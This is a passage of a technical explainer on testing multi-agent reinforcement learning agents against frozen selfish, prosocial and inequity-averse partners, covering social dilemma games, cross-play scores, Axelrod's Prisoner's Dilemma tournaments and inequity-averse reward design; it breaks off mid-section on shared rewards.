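# Testing multi-agent learners against fixed selfish, prosocial and inequity-averse partners

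## The games, the frozen partners and the scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent observes part of its environment's state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into probabilities over actions. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, each with its own reward. These games range from pure contests to pure teamwork. Mixed-motive games fall between the two, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they do among fishermen who share a lake.

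How well an agent plays a mixed-motive game depends on who plays with it. One way to test an agent is to train other policies beforehand, freeze them, and have the agent play with them. The agent being tested, or the method used to train it, is called the learner, and the fixed policies are called frozen partners. Much of the literature uses three kinds of partner. A selfish partner is trained only on its own reward, a prosocial partner on the combined reward of all players, and an inequity-averse partner on its own reward minus penalties for earning less or more than others.

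### One player's policy is another player's environment

The usual formal model is the Markov game, which has N players and a set of states. In state s, each player i observes part of the state and picks an action aᵢ. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state s′ based on the current state and all the players' actions, and each player receives its own reward rᵢ. The players' rewards need not be identical or sum to zero.

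Now take the seat of player i, and write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everybody else. What follows from player i's action is then

Pr(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do and π₋ᵢ is the probability that their policies do it. (If the partners have memory, what they remember counts as part of the state.) The rules of the game enter through T and the partners through π₋ᵢ, and only the product of the two reaches player i. An orchard that grows back slowly and a neighbour who eats fast can come to much the same thing.

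Changing the partners changes the problem player i faces, even though the rules stay the same. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a test suite on this fact. While the partners are still learning, their joint policy π₋ᵢ changes, and player i has to keep adapting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call this a non-stationary environment in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Once the partners stop learning, π₋ᵢ is constant, and finding the best reply to them becomes an ordinary single-agent problem, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

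### Clean Up and Harvest

Much of this research uses two small grid-world games, Clean Up and Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules that later work starts from. Five players move around a map, and each sees only a 15-by-15 window of it. A player earns 1 for eating an apple. Every player can also fire a fining beam. If the beam hits another player, the sender loses 1 and the target loses 50. If it misses, nobody loses anything. There are no other rewards.

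In Clean Up, apples grow in a field at a rate that depends on the state of a river elsewhere on the map. On each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and stops at saturation. (The appendix gives the growth probability as 0.125x, where x is the river's "saturation". Taken literally, this would mean apples grow faster as the river gets dirtier, so x presumably measures how far the river is from saturation.) Each episode starts with the river saturated, so no player gets any reward until someone leaves the field and removes waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no reward, and the players who stayed in the field are closest to the apples that grow as a result.

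Harvest has no river. Whether an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two grid steps of its spot.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. In Harvest, a patch with only one apple left grows back slowly at first, and a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends. Clean Up is what economists call a public goods problem, because a player has to give up some of its own reward to help the group. Harvest is a commons problem. A player only has to hold back, but others may take any apples it leaves.

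The rules of both games have changed between versions. Harvest is based on a game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), in which the beam imposed a time-out. The 2018 version replaced the time-out with a fine. In the 2021 Melting Pot suite, Clean Up has seven players and a beam that removes its target for 50 steps. The suite's open version of Harvest has sixteen players and lower regrowth probabilities of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.025 for one, two and three or more neighbours. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation, keeps those lower rates but leaves the river in Clean Up unpolluted for the first 50 steps.

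*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent variant, hides the rules. In its version of Clean Up, waste comes in five hues and three shades, and players can clear it only with the right ordered pair of tools. Seven of the sixteen pairs have an effect, and the set of working pairs changes from episode to episode. Its version of Harvest has apples in five colours and three stages of ripeness, with hidden rewards and regrowth rates for each. Either game has tens of millions of possible rule sets, but the underlying dilemma is the same as before.

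Because of these changes, the same conflict between players can lower the group's total score much more in one version than in another. Under the 2018 rules, a single fine takes 51 points from the total, the value of 51 apples. When a beam instead removes a player for 50 steps, the group loses at most what that player would have contributed in that time.

### What makes a game a social dilemma

The definition of a social dilemma comes from two-player matrix games, in which each player chooses once, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe such a game: R for each player when both cooperate, P for each when both defect, S for a player who cooperates while the other defects, and T for the one who defects. In the version that Leibo and colleagues adopted in 2017, the game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a reason to defect. That reason can be greed,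 when exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with it (T > R), or fear, when defecting is better than being exploited (P > S). Their three standard examples differ only in which of these reasons apply.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | both |

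In Clean Up or Harvest no button reads "cooperate". Cooperation there is a property of a whole policy, spread over hundreds of moves, and it comes in degrees. A sequential social dilemma is accordingly a Markov game together with two sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting, whose average payoffs meet conditions like those above. Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to N players, dropping the third inequality on the way. Let k be the number of a player's co-players who cooperate, from 0 to N − 1. Write C(k) for what the player then earns on average by cooperating and D(k) for what it earns by defecting. The conditions are:

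- mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: C(N − 1) > D(0);
- mutual cooperation beats being exploited: C(N − 1) > C(0);
- fear, D(k) > C(k) when k is small, or greed, D(k) > C(k) when k is large, or both.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the two curves against k and shows every condition. The right end of the cooperation curve must lie above the left end of both curves. The game has fear if the defection curve is higher on the left, and greed if it is higher on the right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a single co-player, the cooperation line rises from 0 to 3 and the defection line from 1 to 4, so defection is higher throughout.

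Researchers measure these curves with trained policies because nobody can work them out by hand for a game with moving players and growing apples. Hughes and colleagues created cooperators and defectors by altering the games. They barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest, and they removed the cleaning action from the free-riders in Clean Up. For SocialJax, Guo and colleagues instead trained cooperators on a common reward and defectors on individual reward, then averaged over 30 episodes. They found greed in Clean Up, where at least three cooperators have to clean before apples grow, but a defector earns more once enough of them do. They found fear in Open Harvest, where a player among only cooperators does better by cooperating too, but one defector who eats the last apple of each patch is enough to hurt everybody badly.

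The curves depend on the sampled policies as much as on the game, so different cooperators and defectors would give different curves. Even so, the two diagrams can be used to predict how the choice of partners will affect a test. With purely cooperative partners, an agent will score better by free-riding in Clean Up, where the temptation is greed, and by showing restraint in Harvest. If its partners all defect, restraint in Harvest will lower its score.

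### Self-play, cross-play and frozen partners

The cheapest test is self-play, in which copies of the learner, or agents that trained alongside it, take all the seats. Its result is essentially the training score. In cross-play the agents come from separate training runs. For a two-player game, train the same method S times with different random seeds and let J(i, j) be the expected return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard scores:

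self-play score = (1/S) · Σ J(i, i)

cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ J(i, j), over all i ≠ j

The difference between them measures how far the agents depend on habits that only their training partners share.

A toy game shows how much better agents can score with their training partners than with strangers. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) found that agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1.0 in training, then fail to coordinate with agents from another run that have settled on a different one. Two strangers who each pick at random among the nine would score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the sensible choice for strangers because it is the only one that stands out,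 but agents trained in self-play never settle on it.

Lanctot and colleagues measured the same effect in games with movement. In Laser Tag, where two players score by hitting each other with a beam, pairs that had learned together earned 30.44 on a small map, while pairs from separate runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a map where the players saw less of each other, the loss was 71.7%. In an apple-picking game without a beam, it was only 0.3%, presumably because the players hardly needed each other. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also reports a small gap for driving agents, with cross-play success close to self-play across five independently trained seeds. The gap therefore depends on the game and the method, so researchers have to measure it each time.

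Cross-play is also limited because all the partners are trained with the same method. Wolski and colleagues tested whether the details of the implementation matter. They trained agents with 22 implementations of one method for a cooperative card game, discarded the eleven that performed badly even in self-play, and paired up the rest. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from their own implementation and 4.85 with partners from another. This suggests that implementation differences matter little in that game, but it doesn't test the effect of changing the agents' objective. In a mixed-motive game, if every run of a selfish method produced an agent that strips the orchard, self-play and cross-play would give the same results. Neither would show how such an agent treats a partner that holds back, or how a restrained agent fares with a partner that doesn't.

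Frozen partners fill that gap, because the tester chooses how they behave. The learner meets them zero-shot, meaning that it has never trained with them and does not train during the test. Freezing the partners' parameters makes the test repeatable. Every learner faces the same policies, so once enough episodes have averaged out random differences between them, a difference in score comes from the learner. If the partners kept learning, the second learner tested would face partners already shaped by the first. A frozen partner can still react within an episode. For example, one of the Melting Pot partners for Clean Up cleans only if other players are cleaning. But a frozen partner cannot discover, over many episodes, a new way to take advantage of the learner, so a good score against it does not guarantee a good score against a partner that can.

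A high training score may not predict how an agent does with unfamiliar partners, because the agent learns only from the situations its training partners create. In the 2021 Melting Pot experiments, prosocial variants of two learning methods did about as well in self-play as the ordinary variants in versions of Stag Hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky, a game about agreeing on one of two options. With unfamiliar partners, the prosocial variants dropped towards the level of random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had practised only cooperation, so defectors could exploit them. In a competitive game, the training score can be even less informative, because two equally bad players also split their games evenly. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes an agent whose self-play win rate stayed near 50% while its win rate outside self-play fell to 21.6%.

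### Four returns

When learners play with frozen partners, "the score" can mean several things. Suppose an episode has T steps and N players, of whom m are learners and N − m are partners.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Individual return of player i | Rᵢ = rᵢ(1) + rᵢ(2) + … + rᵢ(T) |
| Collective return | R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N; divided by N, the per-capita return |
| Focal return | (1/m) · Σ Rᵢ over the learners |
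| Partner return | (1/(N − m)) · Σ Rᵢ over the frozen partners |

Testers average each of these over many episodes. Training usually uses a discounted sum instead, in which later rewards count for less. Definitions also vary slightly. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, describe collective return as the sum of all rewards, but their formula also divides by episode length. Figures from two papers may therefore be on different scales, so it helps to check before comparing them.

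In self-play m equals N, so focal return and per-capita return are the same number and the choice between them does not arise. With partners present they come apart, because

collective return = m × focal return + (N − m) × partner return.

When one learner plays with four partners, four of the five returns averaged into the per-capita score belong to the partners, not the learner being tested. In a hypothetical example, two learners are each tested in Clean Up with four selfish partners. Learner A spends nearly the whole episode cleaning the river, while learner B cleans a little and eats many apples.

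| | Focal return | Partner return | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 10 | 60 | 250 |
| Learner B | 30 | 25 | 130 |

A scores far higher than B on collective return, although it earns a sixth of what each of its partners earns. B scores three times as high as A on focal return. Both rankings are correct, because collective return measures how the whole group fares with the learner in it, while focal return measures how the learner itself fares. Partner return comes closest to measuring the learner's effect on others. Leibo and colleagues suggest it as a secondary measure for that reason, since they have in mind agents that will one day act among people. Measures of how evenly the reward is shared, such as equality and Nash welfare, require each agent's return and cannot be calculated from the total alone.

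Focal return can also be a poor measure of how well an agent cooperates. The 2023 Melting Pot contest ranked entries by their rescaled focal return on 51 test scenarios that the entrants had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate how capable each entry was at different kinds of cooperation. By these estimates, some low-scoring entries were better cooperators than entries ranked above them. The top entries tended to do well in scenarios that required no cooperation.

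## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments: how the field of opponents picks the winner

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to work through a whole test by hand. In each round, both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A match lasts ten rounds. Three fixed rules stand in for the policies that training might produce in the learners: always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The fixed partners use the same three rules.

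Only the match between tit-for-tat and always-defect needs explaining. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and earns 0, while always-defect earns 5. Both then defect for nine rounds and earn 1 each time, so always-defect wins 14 to 9. In each cell of the table, the first number is the learner's own score (its individual return) and the second is the joint score (the collective return).

| Learner | Partner: always-cooperate | Partner: always-defect | Partner: tit-for-tat |
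|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 / 60 | 0 / 50 | 30 / 60 |
| Always-defect | 50 / 50 | 10 / 20 | 14 / 23 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 / 60 | 9 / 23 | 30 / 60 |

The middle column shows that always-cooperate earns nothing in ten rounds against the defector but has by far the highest joint score, because its partner earns 50. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point per round and gives the defector 4 more, so the total rises by 3. Cooperating with a cooperator also raises the total, by 1. Cooperation therefore raises the joint score regardless of who loses points, and always-cooperate stays in first place on that measure with any mix of these three partners.

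A player's own score depends on the mix of partners. The next table shows the average score for two mixes, one with equal shares of each type and one with 60% tit-for-tat and 20% of each of the other types.

| Learner | Own, equal shares | Own, 60% tit-for-tat | Joint, equal shares | Joint, 60% tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 20.0 | 24.0 | 56.7 | 58.0 |
| Always-defect | 24.7 | 20.4 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
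| Tit-for-tat | 23.0 | 25.8 | 47.7 | 52.6 |

Always-defect leads in the first field and comes last in the second. To see where the lead changes hands, let c, d and t be the shares of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat among the partners. Tit-for-tat earns more than always-defect when

30c + 9d + 30t > 50c + 10d + 14t, which simplifies to 16t > 20c + d.

Always-defect stays in front because enough partners cooperate unconditionally, and defectors hardly affect its lead. A test needs defectors to distinguish tit-for-tat from always-cooperate, because those two learners score differently only with defectors.

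### Axelrod's tournaments

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1980) ran this kind of test on fourteen rules submitted by game theorists from five disciplines. Each match lasted 200 moves and used the payoffs above. Each rule played every other rule, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ranked the rules by average points. Two players who always cooperated would score 600 each, and two who always defected would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first with an average of 504.

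The top eight rules, and none of the others, were "nice", Axelrod's word for a rule that is never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves. Nice rules scored about 600 with one another, so their order depended on their scores with the other rules. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, traced that order largely to two low-scoring "kingmakers". The more important one, Downing's rule, estimated how the other player responded to its moves and then picked the best long-run reply. It initially assumed that the other player would not respond to its moves, so it opened with two defections. Tit-for-tat and the runner-up reacted in a way that led Downing's rule to cooperate, and they scored 597 and 601 with it. The other six nice rules scored between 158 and 309.

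A single opponent, Downing's rule, decided who won the tournament. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; this is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol) gives the full score table. Removing Downing's rule and averaging the remaining scores moves Nydegger's rule from third to first, with 509, and tit-for-tat from first to second, with 498.

Axelrod also noticed that the same rule could do well or badly depending on its opponents. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, was the sample program he had sent to prospective entrants, and it would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The 62 entrants in the second tournament, which Axelrod (1980) reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, knew the results of the first. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats, and it came 24th. The new field included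 a rule called TESTER, which defects on the first move and switches to cooperating if the partner retaliates. If the partner doesn't, TESTER soon starts defecting on every other move. Tit-for-two-tats never faces two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating and averages 1.5 points a move to TESTER's 4. TESTER itself finished 46th because most of the field did retaliate.

Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. He therefore advised players not to envy the other player's success, not to defect first, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

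Axelrod claimed only that tit-for-tat does well in many environments. His first proposition is that no rule is best regardless of its environment. He tested the claim about tit-for-tat in two further ways. In the first, he built six hypothetical tournaments by magnifying the influence of different types of rule from the second round. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the sixth.

The second test simulated future tournaments, in which each rule's share of the field grew or shrank in proportion to its average score. Tit-for-tat led throughout. Harrington's rule, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, increased its share for about two hundred generations, but it had died out by the thousandth because the rules it exploited had disappeared.

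The three-rule example behaves in much the same way. With equal shares, always-defect leads tit-for-tat by 24.7 to 23.0. By the third generation, unconditional cooperators have shrunk from 33% of the field to 26%, and tit-for-tat edges ahead by 21.81 to 21.80. In the fourth, it leads by 21.5 to 20.6. This is an argument for tit-for-tat in populations where failing strategies become rarer. But a tester who fixes the partners also fixes their shares, so in the equal field always-defect would keep its lead throughout the test.

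### Other formats, other scores, other fields

Axelrod's scoring drew early objections. Behr (1981), in *Nice Guys Finish Last—Sometimes*, re-scored the results by victories and by average winning margin. The strategy that maximised points was not necessarily good at outscoring its opponent.

Rapoport and colleagues argued in 2015 that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's format, scoring rule and payoffs as well as on its entrants. When they ranked the first tournament's entrants by wins, tit-for-tat had none and came last. It can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only in reply. The rank correlation between wins and points in that tournament was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, where moves were occasionally carried out incorrectly, the correlation was −0.45.

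They also changed the format, dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sending each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other rule, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's rule, originally second, won 30%, and Stein and Rapoport's, originally sixth, won 25%. They conjectured that tit-for-tat might also lose if a single defection reduced payoffs far more, and cited simulations by Kretz in which different payoff matrices produced different winners.

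Some of these objections are stronger than others. Axelrod had already answered the one about wins. In a game that is not zero-sum, a player can do well without outscoring its partner, and tit-for-tat came first by getting its partners to cooperate, which benefited both sides. His answer seems right for any agent whose goal is reward, because counting wins treats a mixed-motive game as a pure contest. In the three-rule example, always-defect never loses a match in either field, yet it earns the least reward in the second.

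The format result is sound but depends on tiny margins. Two nice rules score close to 600 each, so the last few moves decide a final among them. Against tit-for-tat, Tideman and Chieruzzi's rule scored 600 to 595, exactly what defecting on the last two moves would produce (198 × 3 + 5 + 1 against 198 × 3 + 0 + 1). Timing those defections requires knowing when the match will end, which Axelrod had kept from players in the second tournament.

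The objection that the winner depends on the entrants has held up best, although some of the evidence supports Axelrod's defenders. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980 code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times with different random seeds. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's rule, a more elaborate relative that can break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Axelrod's winner was therefore the most likely one, but a different random seed could easily have produced another. The code of the first tournament is lost. In a reconstruction from the published descriptions, on the blog *Un peu de math*, Grofman's rule, another fundamentally cooperative strategy, came first instead.

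Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a pool of 209 later ones. When they added one to four, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the resulting tournaments. When they added all 209, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat finished lower. Giving each move a 1% chance of flipping also reordered the original 63, and Borufsen's rule again finished above tit-for-tat. The original strategies had an unusually high cooperation rate, averaging 75%. Many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and had designed their rules to cooperate with it.

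One finding from that work bears directly on testing with a few fixed partners. Axelrod had reported that a rule's scores against just five of the 63 programs predicted its overall average almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.979. In the reproduction the figure was 0.957. A handful of well-chosen partners can thus stand in for a large field, provided that the field is the one they came from. (How to choose and weight partners for larger test sets is a problem of its own.)

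Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, varied the field by drawing random groups from 195 strategies. They ran 45,600 tournaments, with and without noise and with fixed or random match lengths. No strategy did well in every type of tournament. In most types, winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average member of their field, which is hard to turn into advice without knowing the field. The revised recommendations keep reciprocity, and keep niceness when there is no noise or matches are long. They drop Axelrod's warnings against envy and cleverness, because being a little envious helps and being clever is fine.

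### From written rules to trained policies

Many of the top strategies in these newer tables were trained. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), tit-for-tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 entrants. In Knight and colleagues' field of 272, eleven of the top sixteen strategies were trained. But their designers had trained them against strategies from the same software library that supplied most of the field, so the tournament barely tested them with unfamiliar partners. Glynatsi and colleagues make the same point, calling the trained strategies' success in standard tournaments expected.

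In all these tournaments a move is either "cooperate" or "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, moved the test to games whose moves have no such labels. In Coins, the simpler of their two games, two players move around a five-by-five board on which coins appear in either player's colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest when each player takes only coins of its own colour.

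Agents trained in self-play with rewards for their own points learned to grab every coin and became the fixed defectors, D. Agents trained the same way but rewarded for both players' points learned to leave the other player's coins alone and became the fixed cooperators, C. D and C are early versions of the selfish and prosocial partners in later tests.

The learner they wanted to judge was amTFT, short for approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which switches between a cooperative and a selfish policy during a single game:

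1. It starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of the partner's actions with what that policy would have done in the partner's place.
2. If the two differ, it simulates the game forward from both actions. The difference in the partner's expected reward is the partner's gain from deviating.
3. It adds up these gains. Once the sum passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for k steps, with k long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
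4. It then wipes the slate clean and returns to cooperating.

To score a strategy X, let S₁(X, Y) be the average return of a player using X with a partner using Y, and S₂(X, Y) the partner's return. The three measures are:

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X), how well X does with a copy of itself;
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D), how much worse X does against a defector than another defector would;
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D), how much a partner gains by cooperating with X instead of defecting.

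Each pairing's result is an average over 1,000 games. The results for Coins also include Grim, which switches to the selfish policy for the rest of the game after a single action that departs from its cooperative policy.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT left its partner better off for cooperating, and it gave up little to do so. Grim behaved almost exactly like a defector, even when paired with a copy of itself, because two cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin and Grim treats any action it did not expect as a betrayal. amTFT instead checks whether the action gained the partner anything, so harmless differences do not trigger retaliation.

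These measures keep apart things that a joint score would merge. The pairwise results behind them show the same reversal as the ten-round example.

| Learner | Own, with cooperator | Own, with defector | Own, with amTFT | Joint, with defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 | 53 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 | 4 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 | 18 |

Against the defector, the cooperator has the worst own score but the best joint score. As before, the mix of partners affects which strategy leads on own score. With equal shares of these three partners, the defector leads with 47.7, followed by amTFT with 39.3 and the cooperator with 25.7. If 60% of the partners are amTFT and 20% are each of the other two types, amTFT leads with 48.8 and the other two tie at 41.4.

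Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested strategies against a partner that could keep learning, by holding each strategy fixed and training a new selfish agent against it. The agent learned to exploit the cooperator, but it learned to cooperate with amTFT, and both players ended up with more.

However, their fixed partners covered only the two extremes, and both came from the same training schemes as amTFT's own two policies. A partner that cooperates to a limited degree, or that is averse to earning less than others, might have produced a different ranking. They suggested that an inequity-averse reward could replace the summed one when training the cooperative policy, but did not try it.

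## How selfish, prosocial and inequity-averse partners are made

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained both defectors and cooperators with one method by changing the reward. Testers make selfish, prosocial and inequity-averse partners the same way, changing only the reward used in training. An apple still adds 1 to the score of whoever eats it, and testers still report returns in those scores. Let rᵢ be the reward the game gives player i in one step, and let uᵢ be player i's utility, the number player i is trained to increase.

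A selfish partner has the utility uᵢ = rᵢ. A prosocial partner has uᵢ = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N, which is the same for every player.

The inequity-averse utility comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain behaviour in laboratory games. In the dictator game, for instance, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Somebody who cared only about money would give nothing, but most subjects give between 10% and 50%. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is

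uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The first sum counts only players who are ahead of i, and the second only players who are behind. So α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. These are handy names, as long as nobody takes them for feelings.

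Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people have a larger α than β, but later evidence is mixed. Hughes and colleagues tested a range of values in their agents and got the strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The table shows how these weights affect a partner playing with one other player, in a single step, with the fining beam from the 2018 rules.

| What happens | Selfish | Prosocial | Inequity-averse |
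|---|---|---|---|
| The partner eats an apple alone | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| The other player eats an apple alone | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Both eat an apple | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The other player eats and the partner fines it | −1 | −50 | −3.4 |

Many people would take "inequity-averse" to mean "fair", and would expect a fair partner to leave some apples for others. This one gives up a twentieth of an apple's value when it eats alone and loses five apples' worth when the other player does. It is strongly envious and barely guilty. It even has a reason to fine a player for eating, because −3.4 is better than −5. (With five players, one apple is not enough. Paying for the fine also puts the partner behind the three bystanders, so by the same arithmetic fining pays only once somebody is five apples ahead of everyone else.)

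*Role Play* (Long, Wen and colleagues, 2024) trained one partner of each kind for a test and showed the same imbalance. Its inequity-averse partner for Clean Up had only a small penalty for being ahead and harvested whenever there were apples.

### Comparing running totals

Fehr and Schmidt wrote their formula for games with a single payoff at the end. In Harvest, one player may eat at step 10 and another at step 11. Applied step by step, the formula would penalise both players twice, although they finish level. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player a smoothed running total,

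eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ is the discount factor used in training and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The two penalties compare these totals instead of the rewards of the current step. The first term of the utility is still the plain reward.

An apple now counts for 1 in the step when a player eats it, γλ in the next step, (γλ)² in the one after, and so on. The penalties therefore last much longer than the reward. If nothing else happens, the apple's total count is 1/(1 − γλ). If γλ is 0.9, a partner that eats one apple alone loses a total of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to guilt. If γλ is 0.975, it loses 0.05 × 40 = 2, which is more than the apple was worth. Envy grows by the same factor, so it remains a hundred times as strong as guilt. Two testers who both report α = 5 and β = 0.05 may still have made quite different partners, and a reader needs γ and λ to tell whether they did.

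Researchers usually choose such weights by trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead tried to estimate one from data on 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well. The guilt weight, 1.118, was how much more a participant's happiness dropped after a partner's bad outcome when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Agents trained with this weight in a similar lottery chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the participants, 39.8% for agents with a weight of 1, and 10.1% for selfish agents.

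The idea is good, but the estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so it is hard to distinguish from 0 or 8. Each weight also had only one training run. The close match to human choices may well be luck.

### Guilt in Clean Up, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues first checked the two penalties in small games where two players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, a player could send all its remaining apples to the other room. Agents with the guilt penalty pressed the button, although it could only lower their own score. In another, the player with fewer apples could destroy what was left of the other's supply. Agents with the envy penalty did so, although they gained nothing. Selfish agents pressed neither button.

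They then trained groups of five in Clean Up and Harvest. Selfish agents did badly in both.

| Game | Guilt (averse to being ahead) | Envy (averse to being behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Large gain when all five have it; two agents do much of the cleaning | No gain |
| Harvest | Small gain when all five have it | Large gain, even when only one of the five has it |

Guilt works better in Clean Up because an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by removing waste, which lets more apples grow for the others. Agents easily learn this by trial and error. In Harvest, an agent has to leave apples alone, and whether that narrows the gap depends on where the remaining apples are. Fines work in Harvest because they arrive just as somebody is over-harvesting. In Clean Up, a fine may drive a player out of the orchard, but it doesn't make cleaning attractive.

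When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared in both games. This supports their view that the penalties work as an early warning, by turning a distant loss for the group into an immediate one for the agent.

In Harvest, the agents ate many more apples, but their collective return rose much less, because "huge amounts of collective resource are lost to fines". One envious partner can therefore keep the apples from running out and still leave the group with a low collective return.

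Guilt has a different weakness, which is that it needs company. Hughes and colleagues show this with a simple model. Say that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, which is less. If x of the N players cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group average by (d − c)x/N. Guilt with weight g takes away g times that lead, so defecting stops paying when

d − g(d − c)x/N < c, which simplifies to x/N > 1/g.

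If nobody else cooperates, a defector is ahead of nobody and has no guilt to avoid. The condition also requires g to be greater than 1. A β of 0.05 seems too small for that, but the running totals probably raise g enough. With γλ = 0.975, a steady lead counts 40 times over, so g becomes 2 and cooperation can sustain itself once more than half the group cooperates.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", noting that cooperation required a whole group of them. In the formula, an agent with guilt but no envy has the same utility as a selfish agent towards a player who is ahead, so it has no reason to punish a free-rider who is doing well.

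### Shared reward and the lazy agent

Summing everyone's reward looks like the simplest way to make a partner cooperative, and it works in some games. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave an agent the utility (1 − q) · own reward + q · partner's reward. At q = 0.5, this is half the sum of the two rewards, so the best policy is the same as for the full sum.

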